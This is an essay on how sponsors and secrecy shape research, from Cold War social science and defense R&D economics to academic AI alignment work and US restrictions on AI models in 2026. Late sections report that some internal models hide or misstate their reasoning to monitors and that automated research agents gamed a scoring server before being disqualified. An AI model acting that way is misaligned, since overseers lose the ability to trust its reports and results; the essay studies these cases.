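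A Senate committee later looked at 164 foundations, leaving out Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, and found CIA money in nearly half of their grants for international work from 1963 to 1966. A foreign official therefore had reason to distrust an American visitor with such a grant. An honest scholar had no good way to prove that the CIA had not funded the grant, and might not have known whether it had.

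### What the sponsors wanted, and the case of Soviet studies

The government wanted knowledge of particular countries because it had little. In March 1946 it employed about two dozen experts on the Soviet Union. Two years later the CIA had 38 Soviet analysts, of whom only 12 spoke any Russian, according to Engerman's *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy*.

By the time of Camelot, officials were more interested in predictions they could use. The anthropologist Kerry Fosher, who has worked for the military, found the same preference from 2006 on. In a foreword to *The Best-Laid Schemes* (1976), a memoir of this research by the Pentagon official Deitchman, she writes that defense agencies wanted databases, models and simulations because they knew how to buy and use them. She thinks these products fit badly with how people live, since customs change and vary from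 place to place.

The historian David Engerman expected to find that government money had corrupted Soviet studies, but he concluded that the field had kept considerable independence. *Knowing the Enemy*, his essay for the Social Science Research Council, uses Harvard's Refugee Interview Project of the early 1950s as its main example. The Air Force paid almost $1 million for interviews with people who had left the Soviet Union. Some officers wanted help choosing bombing targets, but the project's actual sponsors wanted good sociology. The researchers concluded that the Soviet Union was a stable industrial society whose citizens largely supported it. Engerman told Inside Higher Ed that this was a moderate view at a time when many on the right wanted to push back Soviet power by force.

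Merle Fainsod, a political scientist, got exclusive access to Communist Party records from Smolensk that had ended up in American hands after the war. His 1958 book showed that the party's control was much less complete in practice than on paper. Reviewers used it to question the theory that the Soviet Union was a totalitarian state.

Sponsors could not always get scholars to study the topics they wanted, either. The State Department helped fund scholarly exchanges with the Soviet Union and pressed for more work on current affairs, but only one in six of the Americans who went was a social scientist. Most were historians or scholars of the humanities. The Soviet government probably influenced their research more than the State Department did, because it decided who could come and which sources they could see.

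This is good evidence that sponsors did not dictate conclusions, but we can learn less from it about which questions scholars neglected. Engerman criticizes the field for paying little attention to the Soviet Union's non-Russian peoples, though he attributes this to academic theories, difficult languages and lack of access more than to government pressure. He also found no early scholar who was reluctant in principle to do government work. The founders of Soviet studies saw secret consulting as a natural part of their scholarship, an attitude he calls innocent.

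That attitude was gone by the end of the 1960s, but a later arrangement suggests that military money could still support independent research. In the 1970s, scholars persuaded the Pentagon to fund a national council for Soviet and East European studies and let academics choose the projects. The council funded work on subjects from literature to economics. One scholar with long government ties still wanted the grants to be generous, to make up for the "psychic cost" of taking Defense Department money.

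### Whether Camelot changed the social sciences

Mark Solovey argues in *Project Camelot and the 1960s Epistemological Revolution* (2001) that the scandal led scholars to doubt whether social science could be objective and separate from politics. Rohde disagrees. Many social scientists defended Camelot after its cancellation, and no American professional association condemned it. Scholars were often angrier about the State Department's review, which they saw as censorship, than about the Army's sponsorship. Even Galtung wrote that he saw nothing wrong in general with military funding.

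Rohde's evidence is strong for 1965 and 1966, when Solovey's revolution had barely begun, if it happened at all. But opinion could have changed later, as Vietnam and the CIA revelations gave scholars more reasons for distrust, and Engerman describes a more skeptical generation taking over in the late 1960s. Camelot's critics and defenders were also closer on objectivity than they may have seemed. According to SSRC's *The Minerva Controversy; a Cautionary Tale*, Jessie Bernard defended the project partly by arguing that research on social systems was ideological wherever scholars did it.

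Rohde's account is more convincing on the institutions. SORO changed its name in 1966, and several senior researchers left. The scandal led at least one of them, Robert Boguslaw, back to academic life, at Washington University in St. Louis. Counterinsurgency research continued, but the split between military-funded researchers and the rest of their disciplines widened. By Rohde's account, this eventually led to a group of for-profit research companies with little connection to academic social science. The campus protests of 1969 gave the military another reason to look beyond universities.

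As a result, outside scholars lost a chance to object. Galtung could criticize Camelot before it started because SORO had invited him and he had its task statement. A company with a classified contract would have had no reason to send him a task statement.

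## What economists have measured about defense research and secrecy

Economists have tried to fill a gap in the histories by comparing scientists, companies and inventions that defense policy affected to different degrees. Their results seem to conflict. Some suggest that public money mostly raises scientists' pay and displaces other research, while others suggest that it leads companies to do more research of their own. Most of the data come from companies and patents, so the results apply only partly to universities.

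### Scientists' pay

A government that spends more on research doesn't necessarily get more of it. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explains this by treating research spending as the number of scientists multiplied by their average pay. If the number of scientists is fixed, extra spending can only raise their pay, and one employer can hire more of them only by taking them from another. Crowding out can therefore affect employers who have no dealings with the government. When the Pentagon bids up the pay of electrical engineers, for example, a computer company also has to pay its engineers more and can afford fewer of them.

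Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) compared federal research spending from 1968 to 1994 with the pay that scientists and engineers reported in a national household survey. During the defense build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates suggest that this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. If the whole increase had gone to physicists' salaries, the government would have got only about 4.5 percent more physics. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they ignore its effect on pay.

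His explanation is more convincing because pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). A general boom in engineering would probably have helped both groups. But companies also wanted more electrical engineers in these years for purely commercial reasons, so defense spending may not explain all of the difference.

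Goolsbee accepted that higher pay could eventually attract more people to science, but how many is less clear. *Defensive Hiring*, an analysis of American patents from 1970 to 2019, estimates that when the average market value of patents in a field rises by 1 percent, only 0.14 percent more inventors apply for patents in it. The response was weaker after 1995. These figures cover inventors rather than professors, and a patent's value is only a rough guide to what a researcher expects to earn.

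The supply of scientists can grow much faster when the government also pays for training, as it did in the 1960s, when the number of physics doctorates roughly tripled. But many of the new scientists may be foreigners. By Romer's figures, American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural sciences and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995, and foreign citizens accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Foreigners rarely get security clearances, so the pool a classified program can hire from is smaller and grows more slowly than the field as a whole. That makes the program more likely to take people from existing jobs.

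### Defense money and companies' own research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that companies spent more of their own money on research in the year after the government increased research funding to them or their industry. Economists call this effect crowding in. The researchers used data on 26 industries in 26 developed countries from 1987 to 2009, and on more than 12,000 French companies from 1980 to 2015.

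A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may choose to help industries that are already struggling or thriving. Moretti and his co-authors therefore relied on changes in defense budgets, which mostly follow wars, elections and events such as the end of the Cold War. When a country's defense research budget grows, aerospace companies get a lot more money and textile companies get very little, however well either industry is doing. For the international comparison, the economists predicted each industry's share from American and French spending patterns, then used only the changes in public funding that these predictions could explain.

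By one estimate, a 10 percent increase in public funding raised an industry's own research spending by about 5 percent. Among the French companies studied, the same increase raised the recipient's own spending by about 1.2 percent, though this estimate is statistically weak. The effect on a whole industry may be larger because companies that received no public funding also responded, either by learning from the funded research or by trying to keep up with their rivals.

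At the international averages, these results mean that one public dollar led to $6 of private research. That figure seems implausibly high, and it is a poor guide to industries that depend on the military. In many industries the government pays for very little research, so even a large percentage increase amounts to little money. In American aerospace, where public money covered nearly half of companies' research in 2002, $3.0 billion of defense funding led to an estimated $1.9 billion of private spending, or 64 cents per dollar.

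Companies might respond like this because a government-funded laboratory, and the knowledge its scientists gain, may be useful for the companies' own projects. Public money can also help companies that have trouble borrowing for risky research.

The main estimates from Moretti's group cover only one year, which is too short to train new scientists, so a longer time horizon doesn't explain why their results differ from Goolsbee's. Any additional researchers must have come mainly from other industries, other countries or jobs outside research. Aerospace companies could therefore have expanded while universities and other employers lost engineers to them.

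Moretti and colleagues found that when public funding increased, the number of research workers tended to rise more than their pay, which suggests that employers could find more people. But this was only a correlation. When they tried to isolate the effect of defense money, their estimates for the international data and for individual French companies were too imprecise to settle the question.

They also found that when one government gave an industry more research money, companies in the same industry abroad tended to spend more of their own money on research. An increase in one country's private research had no such effect on companies abroad, and in some comparisons it seemed to discourage them from spending. One explanation they suggest is that governments may require researchers to publish, or may support more basic research. If so, crowding in depends partly on openness, though they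 didn't test what happens when results are secret.

The wider economic benefits of defense research are more doubtful. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied all the major postwar changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies. Increases in civilian research led to more patents and more doctorates in science and engineering, and raised business productivity after 8 to 15 years. They found little evidence that defense research had a lasting effect on productivity within 15 years. Moretti and colleagues did find an effect, but they estimated that the growth of American defense research by a third after the September 11 attacks added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which would be easy to miss in national data. Secrecy may partly explain why defense research does worse, but so may the large share spent developing weapons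 with no civilian use.

### The wartime secrecy orders

The best evidence on secrecy itself comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued secrecy orders like the later one against George Davida. Congress authorized the orders in July 1940 and later added penalties of up to two years in prison. By 1945 the office had issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. It kept secret more than a quarter of the applications from 1942 to 1944 in computing and communications, a category that included radar.

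Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counted the later patents that cited inventions placed under secrecy orders to measure how much other inventors built on them. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had chosen the important inventions for secrecy. Patents under secrecy orders eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations as others of the same type and year.

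But the office lifted almost all the orders at once, on November 30, 1945. By then, an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross therefore compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, and checked whether the difference changed over the course of the war. If secrecy discouraged later inventors, secret patents from 1940 should have done worse, relative to open patents from the same year, than secret patents from 1945 did.

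Gross found no clear effect for all inventions together. He did find one among inventors and companies without a contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the government's wartime research. In this group, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation, relative to open patents of the same age. He found no effect among the government's contractors, possibly because they could get permission to show secret inventions to other military suppliers.

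Two checks support the idea that secrecy caused the difference. The pattern did not appear in citations by the original owner, who knew about the invention all along, or in citations of patents that officials had considered keeping secret but did not.

The difference was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then it faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of later inventions, not as permanent forgetting. But these secrecy orders lasted about five years at most, while British intelligence kept the idea of public-key encryption secret for 27 years. The evidence is also incomplete because the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so most later inventions from the first few years are missing from the data.

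Secrecy also changed what some companies worked on. The larger the share of a company's wartime patent applications in a technology that the office made secret, the less likely the company was to patent in that technology after the war. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a fall in research is more likely, because large companies would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets, yet they reacted less.

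Secrecy also reduced sales for a while. Gross searched the Du Pont company's product catalogs for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other wartime patents. The policy also seems to have achieved its purpose, since new technical terms from secret patents spread through books and other patents only after the war.

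### The places that received wartime contracts

Wartime research also had lasting benefits. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced all the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development. They found that the office's spending created technology clusters around the country, with more new high-tech firms and more jobs until at least the 1970s. They think the clusters kept growing because inventors and companies attracted others. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently toward the technologies the office had funded, which is strong evidence that the funding reshaped research.

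The regional results are weaker evidence that the country gained overall, because some of the people and companies in these clusters might otherwise have settled elsewhere. The government also probably gave many contracts to places that already had good laboratories. It released most of the secret inventions when the war ended, so the results apply to research that was secret for a few years and then became mostly open. A program that stayed secret for decades might have done much less for the places around it.

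### A numerical example

A simple example shows how scarcity, training and secrecy can interact. In a hypothetical field, universities and companies spend $20 million a year to employ 100 researchers at $200,000 each. A defense program then adds $10 million a year. At first the field still has only 100 researchers, so competition raises the cost of each to $300,000. The program hires about 33 of them, and the other employers can afford only about 67.

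Suppose that after ten years, better pay and new fellowships have attracted enough students to bring the cost of a researcher back down to $200,000. The program can now employ 50 researchers, and the other employers can again afford 100. If the program publishes its results, companies may find new uses for them and spend more of their own money. If they add 60 cents for each public dollar, close to the figure for American aerospace, they will spend another $6 million and hire 30 more people.

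| | All researchers | In the program | Elsewhere | Researchers whose results others can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| First years, open program | 100 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| First years, secret program | 100 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| After ten years, open program | 180 | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| After ten years, secret program | 150 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

In the first years, both programs take the same number of people, but only the secret one reduces the research that others can read. After ten years, the open program has helped the rest of the field grow by 30 percent, while the field around the secret program has only recovered its original size. If training hadn't expanded, the field around the secret program would have stayed at 67 researchers.

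The example probably overstates the secret program's value by assuming that all the new researchers could get clearances. It may also leave out some of that value, because some secret results eventually come out and some researchers return to open work, bringing their skills with them.

### How far the results apply to universities

Universities compete for many of the same scientists as companies, so Goolsbee's argument about pay probably applies to them fairly well. The results on crowding in apply less well, because a company can spend more on research when it expects more profit, but a physics department usually has to find another sponsor. Moretti and colleagues counted only the public money that went to companies. When they added public funding for universities and government laboratories, it had no significant effect on what companies spent.

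The evidence on secrecy orders applies only partly to academic scientists. A company under an order lost the right to profit from its invention as well as to discuss it, so its decision to leave a subject is weak evidence of what a professor would do. But the finding that outsiders were slower to build on hidden inventions should also hold for hidden scientific results, because it depends on what outsiders could learn.

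Economists know less about whether funding changes what professors study. According to *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, there is little causal evidence, and most of it concerns the health sciences.

The government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, then kept it roughly flat before adjusting for inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the sudden growth and slowdown caused serious problems in the job market for researchers and did not fix the poor career prospects that put young people off science. Researchers submit more proposals both when funding grows quickly and when it slows, which strains the review system. This money was civilian, so a field can have these problems without any military sponsor or secrecy.

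The most direct evidence on universities is still the decline in their research after the defense cuts around 1970, since crowding out would have led to an increase. Gross and colleagues, who documented that decline, also found that some of the young scientists with Defense Department funding became more likely to patent, so industry gained something from the cuts. But overall, innovation that drew on science appears to have fallen in the affected defense technologies. In those most exposed to the cuts, patents that drew on science increased at first and then declined for a long time. One plausible reason is that companies benefited for a few years from scientists whom universities had already trained, and later ran short because universities were training fewer.

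## Academic alignment research in 2026: people, money and access to models

Alignment research is far smaller than physics was during the Cold War, though larger than academic cryptography was in 1982. In late 2026, probably between 750 and 1,500 people worldwide do technical work in the field full time, and perhaps a quarter of them are at universities. AI companies already hire many of the scientists who might otherwise join university groups. They also own the most capable models, so professors can do some kinds of alignment research only with a company's permission.

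### How many people do the research

The most detailed public count dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organizations working on technical AI safety, a slightly wider category that also includes testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from attack. The compiler then estimated each organization's full-time safety staff from its website, LinkedIn pages and publications. The total came to about 600 people in 67 organizations, twice the estimate for 2022. Sorting the list by employer gives roughly these numbers:

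| Employer | Researchers | Largest groups on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 265 | Apart Research (40), METR (31), MATS (20) |
| Companies | 165 | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), Goodfire (29) |
| Universities | 135 | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group (15), David Bau's group (12) |
| Governments | 50 | UK AI Security Institute (50) |

Many of these figures are guesses, and the likely errors are mostly undercounts. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed, and that many academics do relevant work without calling it AI safety. The list also includes very few Chinese groups. It counts company teams only if they work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One reader thought Google DeepMind had more than 40 people on such teams.

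The compiler had also raised the estimates for earlier years after finding people the first count had missed. Based on the size of those revisions, another reader suggested the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. The field was growing by about 21 percent a year. At that rate, the original list would have reached about 750 people by the end of 2026, and the highest corrected figure about 1,500.

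Another 500 people worked on AI policy and governance. The compiler put CAISI, the US Commerce Department's unit for testing advanced AI models, in this group and counted ten people there. By this count, nearly all the government researchers doing technical safety work were in Britain.

Much of the training also takes place outside universities, in fellowships, which are short research programs with an experienced mentor. Their organizers expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish in 2026, more than the whole field employs. Many of the programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, but the share is probably lower for less selective or part-time programs.

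Employers have plenty of beginners to choose from but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Losing a few dozen experienced people would therefore hurt the field more than one would expect from total headcount. Princeton's physicists had a similar worry in 1945.

### Who pays for university work

Philanthropists have paid for much of the field's growth. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Universities competed with nonprofits and companies for this money.

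The UK AI Security Institute started a grant program called the Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million and a limit of £1 million per grant. Companies and foundations contributed along with the government. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including money from OpenAI.

The US National Science Foundation has spent less on safety specifically. In 2023 it started a $20 million program on safe machine learning, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. Late that year OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers.

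These four programs total roughly $100 million over about three years, and universities received only part of it. Project Vela spent $20 million a year on seismology in the 1960s, when a dollar bought several times as much. Academic AI research as a whole gets far more public money than alignment does, but still little compared with what companies spend. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats an older comparison in which the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defense academic AI research and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

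A university group can at least apply to several kinds of funder, as Heezen did when he mapped the seafloor. But the companies that contribute to these grants also make the models the researchers study. A professor who hopes for money, a job or model access from a company has some reason to be careful about criticizing it, even if nobody at the company asks for that.

### How companies draw researchers out of universities

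Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go into industry, but the share fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 62.75 percent in 2024, when 31.59 percent went into academia. These figures come from Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, as reported in Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026). *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that 70 percent went straight to industry.

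The number of new AI PhDs grew by 22 percent between 2022 and 2024. Stanford HAI, the institute that runs the survey, reports that all of this growth went to academia. It also states in its headline that industry's share stayed flat, but by Boston's figures that share fell from 77 percent to 62.75 percent, while the number of graduates going to companies stayed about the same. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and 62.75 percent of 122 is about 77.

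So companies were still hiring as many new PhDs as before, and universities hired the additional ones. Universities may have become more attractive, or companies may have stopped expanding this kind of hiring. Some of the academic jobs may be temporary. The figures also cover all of AI, of which alignment is a very small part. Still, they are evidence against the idea that companies are steadily emptying AI departments of young researchers.

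The supply of researchers from abroad looks less secure. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year.

Evidence about professors is mostly anecdotal. Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University, which had about five researchers, closed in 2024 after he went to work for Anthropic. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley helped start the nonprofit Transluce that year, but his university group stayed open. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes academic experts as constantly moving to company laboratories and back. If many return, counting only departures would exaggerate the loss, as it would have for mathematicians who spent a year at the NSA.

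Pay is probably a large part of the attraction, and universities have to compete with nonprofits as well as companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was offering up to $503,000 a year in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which retells a Business Insider interview. METR had 35 staff, and its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to become many times larger but couldn't find the people. Few universities could offer a young professor close to METR's top salary, so Goolsbee's argument about scarce scientists seems to fit this field.

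Companies also strongly influence what researchers read. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compared company and university papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. Companies published fewer papers (3,578) than universities but received a disproportionate share of the citations, and their citation lead was even larger in research on safety and reliability. OpenAI and Anthropic were widely cited although they had only 64 and 62 papers, with credit for joint work divided. Citations probably overstate companies' scientific influence, because anyone who uses a company's model is likely to cite the paper that introduced it.

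University researchers still write most AI papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the number of AI preprints written only by company researchers roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and grew by another 20 percent in 2025, but academic papers remained the main source of growth. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that about a quarter of papers in the general AI literature involve a company, and that Alibaba is the most frequent partner. The study of governance research found surprisingly little joint work between its companies and universities. Both findings could be right, since the broader study covers many more companies.

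Company influence may also have reshaped the field. *Towards Industrial Convergence* reviews research showing that AI scientists, especially those who work in or with companies, have concentrated on fewer tasks and methods. As in the dispute over Forman's account of physics, it is hard to tell how much of this change the funders caused. Large language models worked so well that many professors would have turned to them whoever funded their work.

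### What universities can study without a company's permission

Some alignment research doesn't require access to a model. A theorist might try to prove when an AI system would have a reason to resist being switched off, or define exactly what it means for a system to pursue a goal. This work takes mathematicians and time, so a university can do it as well as anyone. But few people do it full time. The September 2025 list has only about a dozen researchers in active groups classed as theory or as agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems.

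A much larger group studies open-weight models, whose developers have published their weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, examine and change its internal calculations, and train it further. For example, researchers can look for a pattern inside the model that appears when it makes a false statement, then suppress that pattern and see whether the model becomes more honest. They can also train a small model to have a hidden flaw and test whether their methods find it.

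Researchers can't tell from a model's weights how it came to behave as it does. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture to a Harvard class on AI safety, distinguishes models with open weights from fully open models, whose developers also release the training data and code. OLMo, Pythia and Marin are fully open. Researchers need a model like these to trace an unwanted behavior to the training documents that caused it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. But a Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, so public organizations can build fully open models too.

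Size is another obstacle. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Storing each in a single byte takes 1.1 terabytes of memory, which requires fourteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and further training takes several times more memory. A university group can therefore have permission to study a model but be unable to afford the hardware. Many groups use models with a few billion weights instead and have to argue that their results apply to larger ones.

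Other studies require a frontier model, and how much the company has to share depends on the question:

- To test whether the model gives dangerous advice or deceives its users, researchers can often just send it prompts and read the answers. They can do this as paying customers, within the company's terms of use.
- To find out whether it is concealing something, they may need the weights, or tools that let them see its internal calculations without copying it.
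- To learn whether a safety method works at full scale, they need to take part in training, or persuade the company to run the experiment.

Stanford HAI reports that 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 came from industry, one from academia and five from collaborations between the two. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce the companies' results or check their safety claims.

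### How far open models trail closed ones

If open-weight models were almost as good as closed ones, professors could use them for nearly all of this research. Open-weight models are months behind, though estimates differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models' test scores as of December 3, 2026, and looked up when a public closed model had first matched them. By this measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

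Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla got about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. The gap is larger in some subjects. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated six to seven months for cybersecurity.

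Benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* looked at 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One explanation is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. This comparison is older than Raschka's, so the size of the difference may have changed.

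A model that is four months old is good enough for many purposes. Researchers probably don't need the latest one to study how language models represent facts, or to test whether a new training method makes them more honest. The delay is more serious when a dangerous behavior first appears in the strongest models, because university researchers could start work on it only after the companies had been using such models for months.

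All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap to the true frontier may be longer, and nobody outside can measure it. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release its Mythos Preview model to the public until it had safeguards against misuse, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By August the company was making heavy use of another model, called Model 2, for coding, agentic work and producing data, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains as a normal part of its research, so it may not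 have been withholding the model for safety reasons.

AI companies could soon widen the gap deliberately. Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how common each opinion was.

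Neither company announced such a policy. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The same sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write out a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. Academic alignment researchers are eager to study this, but if it happens mainly in models that never leave the company, they will have to rely on the company's account or try to produce similar behavior in a weaker model. Their position would be roughly that of academic cryptographers in 1977, who could inspect the tables in DES but not the reasons for the design, except that the cryptographers had the complete cipher and the alignment researchers would not have the model.

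### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI models can now do some alignment research themselves, which may change what universities are short of. The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. They gave AI agents a problem that stands in for the future task of supervising AI systems smarter than people. A small, weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and teaches a stronger model.

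The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak model labeled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model had to learn from those labels. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75 percent after learning from the teacher, it has recovered three quarters of the gap.

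Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23 percent. They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work, each with a different vague suggestion about where to start. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared code and results on a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000.

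One of their methods estimated which kinds of cases the weak teacher tended to get wrong, and combined the teacher's labels with the strong student's initial predictions to produce labels that were more likely to be correct. It then trained the student on the corrected labels and repeated the process, using the improved student to correct them again. This method recovered 78 percent of the gap.

The two percentages overstate the agents' advantage over the human researchers. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers were also adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, which made it easier to find a method that happened to suit this test.

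The methods' results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics but only 47 percent in coding, still about twice what the human-tuned methods recovered there. The second method tested recovered 75 percent in mathematics but worsened results in coding.

The student and teacher were small open-weight models, the larger with about four billion weights. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspected that they had asked Claude Sonnet 4 for its own judgment in too simple a way. Anthropic's summary calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the unreliable-witness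 method, which had recovered 78 percent. The experiment therefore shows only that a good idea failed in a single attempt at full scale, not that the best one would fail.

The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In coding, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked instead of learning to judge them. The researchers detected and disqualified these cases. They found that limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was as low as around ten over hundreds of hours.

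Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because a computer can score every attempt. Much alignment research can't be scored this way. For example, there is no answer key for checking a claim that a model has no hidden goals. Wen and colleagues hope that better methods for weak supervisors would help train agents on these vaguer problems, but their experiment doesn't test this.

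### Whether people or computers are scarcer

Most people in the field, including Barnes, still consider talent the bottleneck. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) makes the same argument, noting that few organizations outside the leading companies and some academic groups can do difficult alignment work quickly. It proposes recruiting from IT consulting firms, which employ hundreds of thousands of people. Wen and colleagues also start from a shortage of researchers but expect the bottleneck to move to designing tests that agents can't game.

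If they are right, the field will need fewer people to run experiments and more who can choose a problem and recognize a false result. Those are mostly senior researchers, who are already the hardest to hire. A professor with good judgment and enough money could then do the work of a much larger group.

Repeating the five-day experiment without a break for a year, 73 runs in all, would cost about $1.3 million, roughly the largest grant the Alignment Project initially offered. That is less than METR might pay three senior researchers, but more than most university groups can spend on computing. Prices may fall, but each run would cost much more with larger models.

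A university could have carried out most of Anthropic's experiment. Opus 4.6 was available to the public, the two Qwen models were open, and Anthropic has released the code and data. Anthropic also uses open-weight models for all projects in its fellowship program. Only the test on Claude Sonnet 4 required access to a company's training system, and that test produced the most important evidence against the agents' success.

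Automation gives universities a second reason to need good models, because they would use them to do the research as well as to study them. Open-weight models may be good enough for much of this work. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models were ahead on tasks of eight to twelve hours. But a company can use its strongest model for its own alignment research without releasing it. A professor would have to compete using an older model, and hiring more students might not make up the difference.

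## United States restrictions on AI research and testing in 2026

University researchers who rely on AI companies for models and results also depend on what the government lets those companies do. In 2026 the US government restricted some AI research and testing without owning or running any of the companies. It acted mostly through private requests and unpublished decisions, so much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials and company staff. The latest reports are from December 6 and 7, and parts of the story may soon change.

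### The June order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most powerful models Anthropic offered, citing national security. The order barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to the June 13 report *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The company probably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship. By the next day the order had drawn widespread criticism, according to *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (Digital Journal, 2026).

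Export rules had also worried academic cryptographers in 1977. But the 2026 order applied to a commercial product and not to scientists' own ideas, so it was probably easier to defend in court. It was certainly easier to enforce, because a single company could cut off every user at once, while the government might have had to prosecute the cryptographers one by one to silence them.

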